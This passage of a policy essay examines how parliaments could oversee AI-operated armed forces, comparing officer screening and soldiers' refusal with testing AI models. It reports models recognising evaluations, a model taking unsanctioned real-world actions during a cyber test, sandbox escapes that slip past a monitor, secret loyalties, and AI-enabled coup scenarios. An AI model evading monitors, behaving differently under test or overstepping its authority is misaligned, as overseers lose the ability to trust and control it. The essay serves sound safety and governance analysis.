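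Speed is a bigger problem for the emergency rule itself. In the Libyan case the Constitutional Court held that the government need not seek consent for a mission that ended before the Bundestag could deal with it. That was sensible for an evacuation by two aircraft, but an AI-operated force might destroy another country's air defences within an hour, and by the same reasoning the Bundestag would never vote on the attack. The Bundestag could close this gap by voting in advance on which automatic responses the government may prepare, and by treating the order to activate them as a deployment. The advance approval would need an expiry date so that it did not become permanent.

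Speed matters most in the approval of individual targets. Annett and Giordano accept that human judgment causes delay, but defend it because they think only humans can weigh proportionality and the risk to civilians. That argument would fail if AI systems became able to do this, as they may. The constitutional argument for delay would still hold, because even a system with excellent judgment would not be answerable to voters. Neither argument justifies waiting when a missile is seconds away, so ministers have to set the limits before the system is switched on. An attack that the government itself chooses to launch can usually wait for a human decision.

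## Screening and refusal when AI systems replace soldiers

Rules about who commands and who must consent can apply whether soldiers or AI systems carry out the orders. Screening and refusal, however, depended on having people in the ranks, so an AI-operated force would need a substitute for each.

### Testing a model instead of judging a career

West Germany's Personnel Screening Board judged senior officers by their past and by what they now said about it. An AI model has no career to examine, but unlike a colonel, it can be run through one scenario ten thousand times with a single detail changed each time, and every copy the army deploys can be identical to the one tested.

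One of the board's problems remains when the applicant is an AI model. Once the board had published its principles, every applicant knew what he ought to say about the plot of 20 July 1944. A model can also work out that it is probably being examined. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's findings from testing models before their release. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

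A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving better because of it. But if a ministry ran such a test a thousand times, it would have only about forty runs in which the model had not raised that possibility, too few to learn much about how it acts when it suspects nothing. Anthropic's audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts, but the company gave almost no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, as the blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

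Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 AISI asked an earlier model, Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

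An AI-operated force with this fault might carry out an unlawful order because it mistook the order for an exercise. The incident also suggests that asking a model about right and wrong is a poor way to predict how it will act.

Trained values can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but this seems to depend on the training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas almost to zero. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. A military model drilled on sample illegal orders might therefore pass an exam on illegal orders and still obey illegal orders of a new kind. Baudissin had a similar reason for wanting soldiers to understand their orders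 instead of relying on drill. Examiners would also need to keep some scenarios secret from the developer.

### Hidden loyalties and control over training

Behavioural tests are weakest against a model that someone has trained to pass them. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes such a model as having a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve its institution but works for somebody else. A senior executive of the company that builds the model is the person most able to give it a secret loyalty, especially if AI systems have replaced the engineers who might have noticed.

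The report recommends audits that examine the model's internal workings, its training data, and its training code, including that code's change history. It also recommends that companies divide development among separate teams and store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places. If the fingerprint later changes, somebody has altered the model. But the fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when the fingerprint was made, and it does not cover instructions that operators add afterwards.

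A parliament could create a board to screen models, similar to the one that screened colonels, with the right to see every file and the power to reject any model. The board would have to examine each major update as a new applicant. Finding qualified members would be harder than in 1955, when plenty of people outside the ministry could judge an officer. If one company is far ahead of the others, perhaps only its own staff could evaluate its models.

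Monitoring a model in service could catch some of what screening misses. AISI tested this by asking models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, but 45 per cent of the attempts it made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

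### What a leader gains by not needing soldiers

Forethought's main argument is that AI could let someone seize power without the cooperation of people who might refuse. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers to take buildings, officials to run ministries, and a population that keeps working. Any of these people may refuse, so the plotter has to persuade or frighten many of them. AI systems that can do the work and obey one person remove that need. They would not have to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

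The danger can arise without anyone planning such a coup in advance. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, who is lawfully commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. Developers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which takes priority. The result would be much like the oath German soldiers swore to Hitler in 1934, except that the robots would be unable to break it.

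The Kapp Putsch of 1920 supports the argument well. Kapp fell because workers went on strike and civil servants refused to work for him. With AI systems to run the ministries and power stations, he could have ignored both. The report describes AI that surpasses the best human experts, along with robots able to do a soldier's work, so the danger depends on how far automation goes. The report may also overestimate human soldiers as a safeguard, since German soldiers mostly kept their oath to Hitler. Soldiers seem to be a better check on a coup, when it is unclear who is in charge, than on crimes ordered by an established government.

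Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. One method is to give each junior officer control of a small group of machines, so that a general still has to work through people who can refuse. Another is to require several people to approve any order to a large group of machines. They also want the military to use AI from several independent suppliers, in case one supplier's AI has a secret loyalty. More tentatively, they suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that only human soldiers should deal with an insurrection. West Germany's 1968 limits already restrict the use of the army at home, but they do not distinguish soldiers from machines.

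### Law-following AI

A system that obeys its commander only within the law would restore some of the lost check. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) contrast such systems with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever instructs them and obey the law only when breaking it would do that person more harm than good. They argue that models can read statutes and look up court decisions themselves, so the approach earlier writers imagined, in which programmers translate a few laws into code, is no longer necessary.

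"Law-Following AI" proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. An agent would have to follow the core of constitutional and criminal law, though perhaps not every minor regulation, and it could sometimes act in ways that might turn out to be illegal. The paper argues that the case for these duties is strongest in government, because officials often have immunity and penalties after the fact deter them less. Anyone who wanted to use an agent there would first have to show that it follows the law.

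West Germany's Soldiers Act requires a soldier to refuse an order that would be a crime. But the act relies partly on the soldier's fear of prosecution, which an AI model does not have. The model's obedience to the law has to come entirely from its design, and the proof of that obedience required before deployment would come from the kind of tests that Mythos 5.2 seems to recognise as tests.

### A hundred soldiers or a hundred copies

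Suppose 100 soldiers receive an unlawful order, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994,

or 99.4 per cent. If 100 copies of one model receive the order and all decide alike, there is really only one decision, and the chance is 5 per cent.

| Who receives the order | Independent decisions | Chance of at least one refusal |
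|---|---|---|
| 100 soldiers deciding separately | 100 | 99.4% |
| 100 soldiers in ten squads, each deciding as a group | 10 | 40.1% |
| 100 machines running four unrelated models | 4 | 18.5% |
| 100 copies of one model | 1 | 5% |

Real soldiers influence one another, so they are probably closer to the second row than the first. Copies of a model may not all make the same decision if their cameras record different scenes.

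The table also overstates the protection that soldiers provide. In every row, an average of five out of a hundred refuse. If an operation fails only when more than half refuse, soldiers who decide separately will practically never stop it. The dozen or so men who stepped out at Józefów did not stop the massacre there. A hundred identical copies of an AI system would all refuse together, so they would stop such an operation 5 per cent of the time.

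A single refusal achieves more when the person refusing can intervene. *Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) gives the example of Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968 while American soldiers were killing the villagers. He challenged the lieutenant in charge and told his crew to shoot if the soldiers fired on him or the people he was rescuing. The massacre would have been worse without him, but the soldiers still killed between 175 and 500 people.

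Developers can also change the 5 per cent. Good training might raise it close to 100, which no army has managed with soldiers. But a leader with private access to a copy of the system could try a thousand wordings of an order until the copy accepted one, and the copies in the field would have no memory of these trials.

### Is a force that can refuse independent again?

The officers of the Kwantung Army thought they could judge for themselves which orders to follow. A government could fairly object that an AI-operated force with the power to refuse orders would be in the same position, and that whoever trained it would share command of it. In the Pfaff ruling, the court accepted some of this risk to protect a soldier's conscience, but a machine's refusal has to be justified by its benefit to everyone else.

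The narrowest approach is to let a system refuse only clearly unlawful orders, such as orders to shoot prisoners or arrest the parliament. This leaves the government free to do almost everything it properly may. But it would not stop a leader with a plausible legal argument. When Papen deposed the Prussian government in July 1932, he had a presidential decree under Article 48, so such a system would probably have obeyed him. Forethought expects that leaders could use AI to write such justifications.

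A system could also be limited to stopping work when it refuses an order, so that it could not arrest ministers or start its own campaign, as the Japanese army did in Manchuria. But inaction can also be decisive. When generals refused to defend Berlin in 1920, the government had to flee. An enemy who learned how to trigger a refusal could disarm the country. Standing down is therefore safest at home and in operations that can wait. Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch that does not depend on the model's judgement, but anyone who controlled it alone could switch off the forces protecting the government.

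Having the system appeal to a court or a parliamentary committee answers the objection best. The system would hold a doubtful order and refer it to that body. This could delay the government, but people with constitutional authority would make the decision. Forethought suggests that a court might veto unlawful orders to large groups of weapons. It also warns that if machines accepted everything a committee said about the law, the committee could seize power. The court should therefore be able to block orders but never issue them, just as the Bundestag can refuse a mission but cannot order one. Emergencies would still need an exception, and leaders would be tempted to stretch it.

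Probasco and Jang discuss a weaker power, which could be added to any of these. They imagine a drone in Thompson's place that warns the soldiers about civilians and reports to headquarters if the commander ignores the warning. The commander keeps control, and the report helps only if headquarters did not give the order.

### Who writes the refusal rules?

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude to spy on Americans en masse or to wage "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, but the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude created a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude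 Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion.

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

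Both sides raised valid concerns. If a company can decide freely what its model refuses, unelected people have a veto over the armed forces. But "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The standard also does not specify who decides what is lawful when the model refuses an order the secretary considers lawful.

The dispute weakens Forethought's hope that refusal rules in contracts would last because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon could remove Anthropic's products without changing the company's terms. Buying from several suppliers protects against secret loyalties, but it also makes removing a supplier easier, because a ministry can buy from the others if one insists on refusals.

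Only a legislature can make rules that bind every supplier. In 1956, West Germany's parliament passed the Soldiers Act, which listed the orders soldiers need not obey. A parliament could write a similar list for AI systems and have a body outside the defense ministry test the systems against it. The list would still be an ordinary law, so a leader with a loyal majority could repeal it before giving a listed order.
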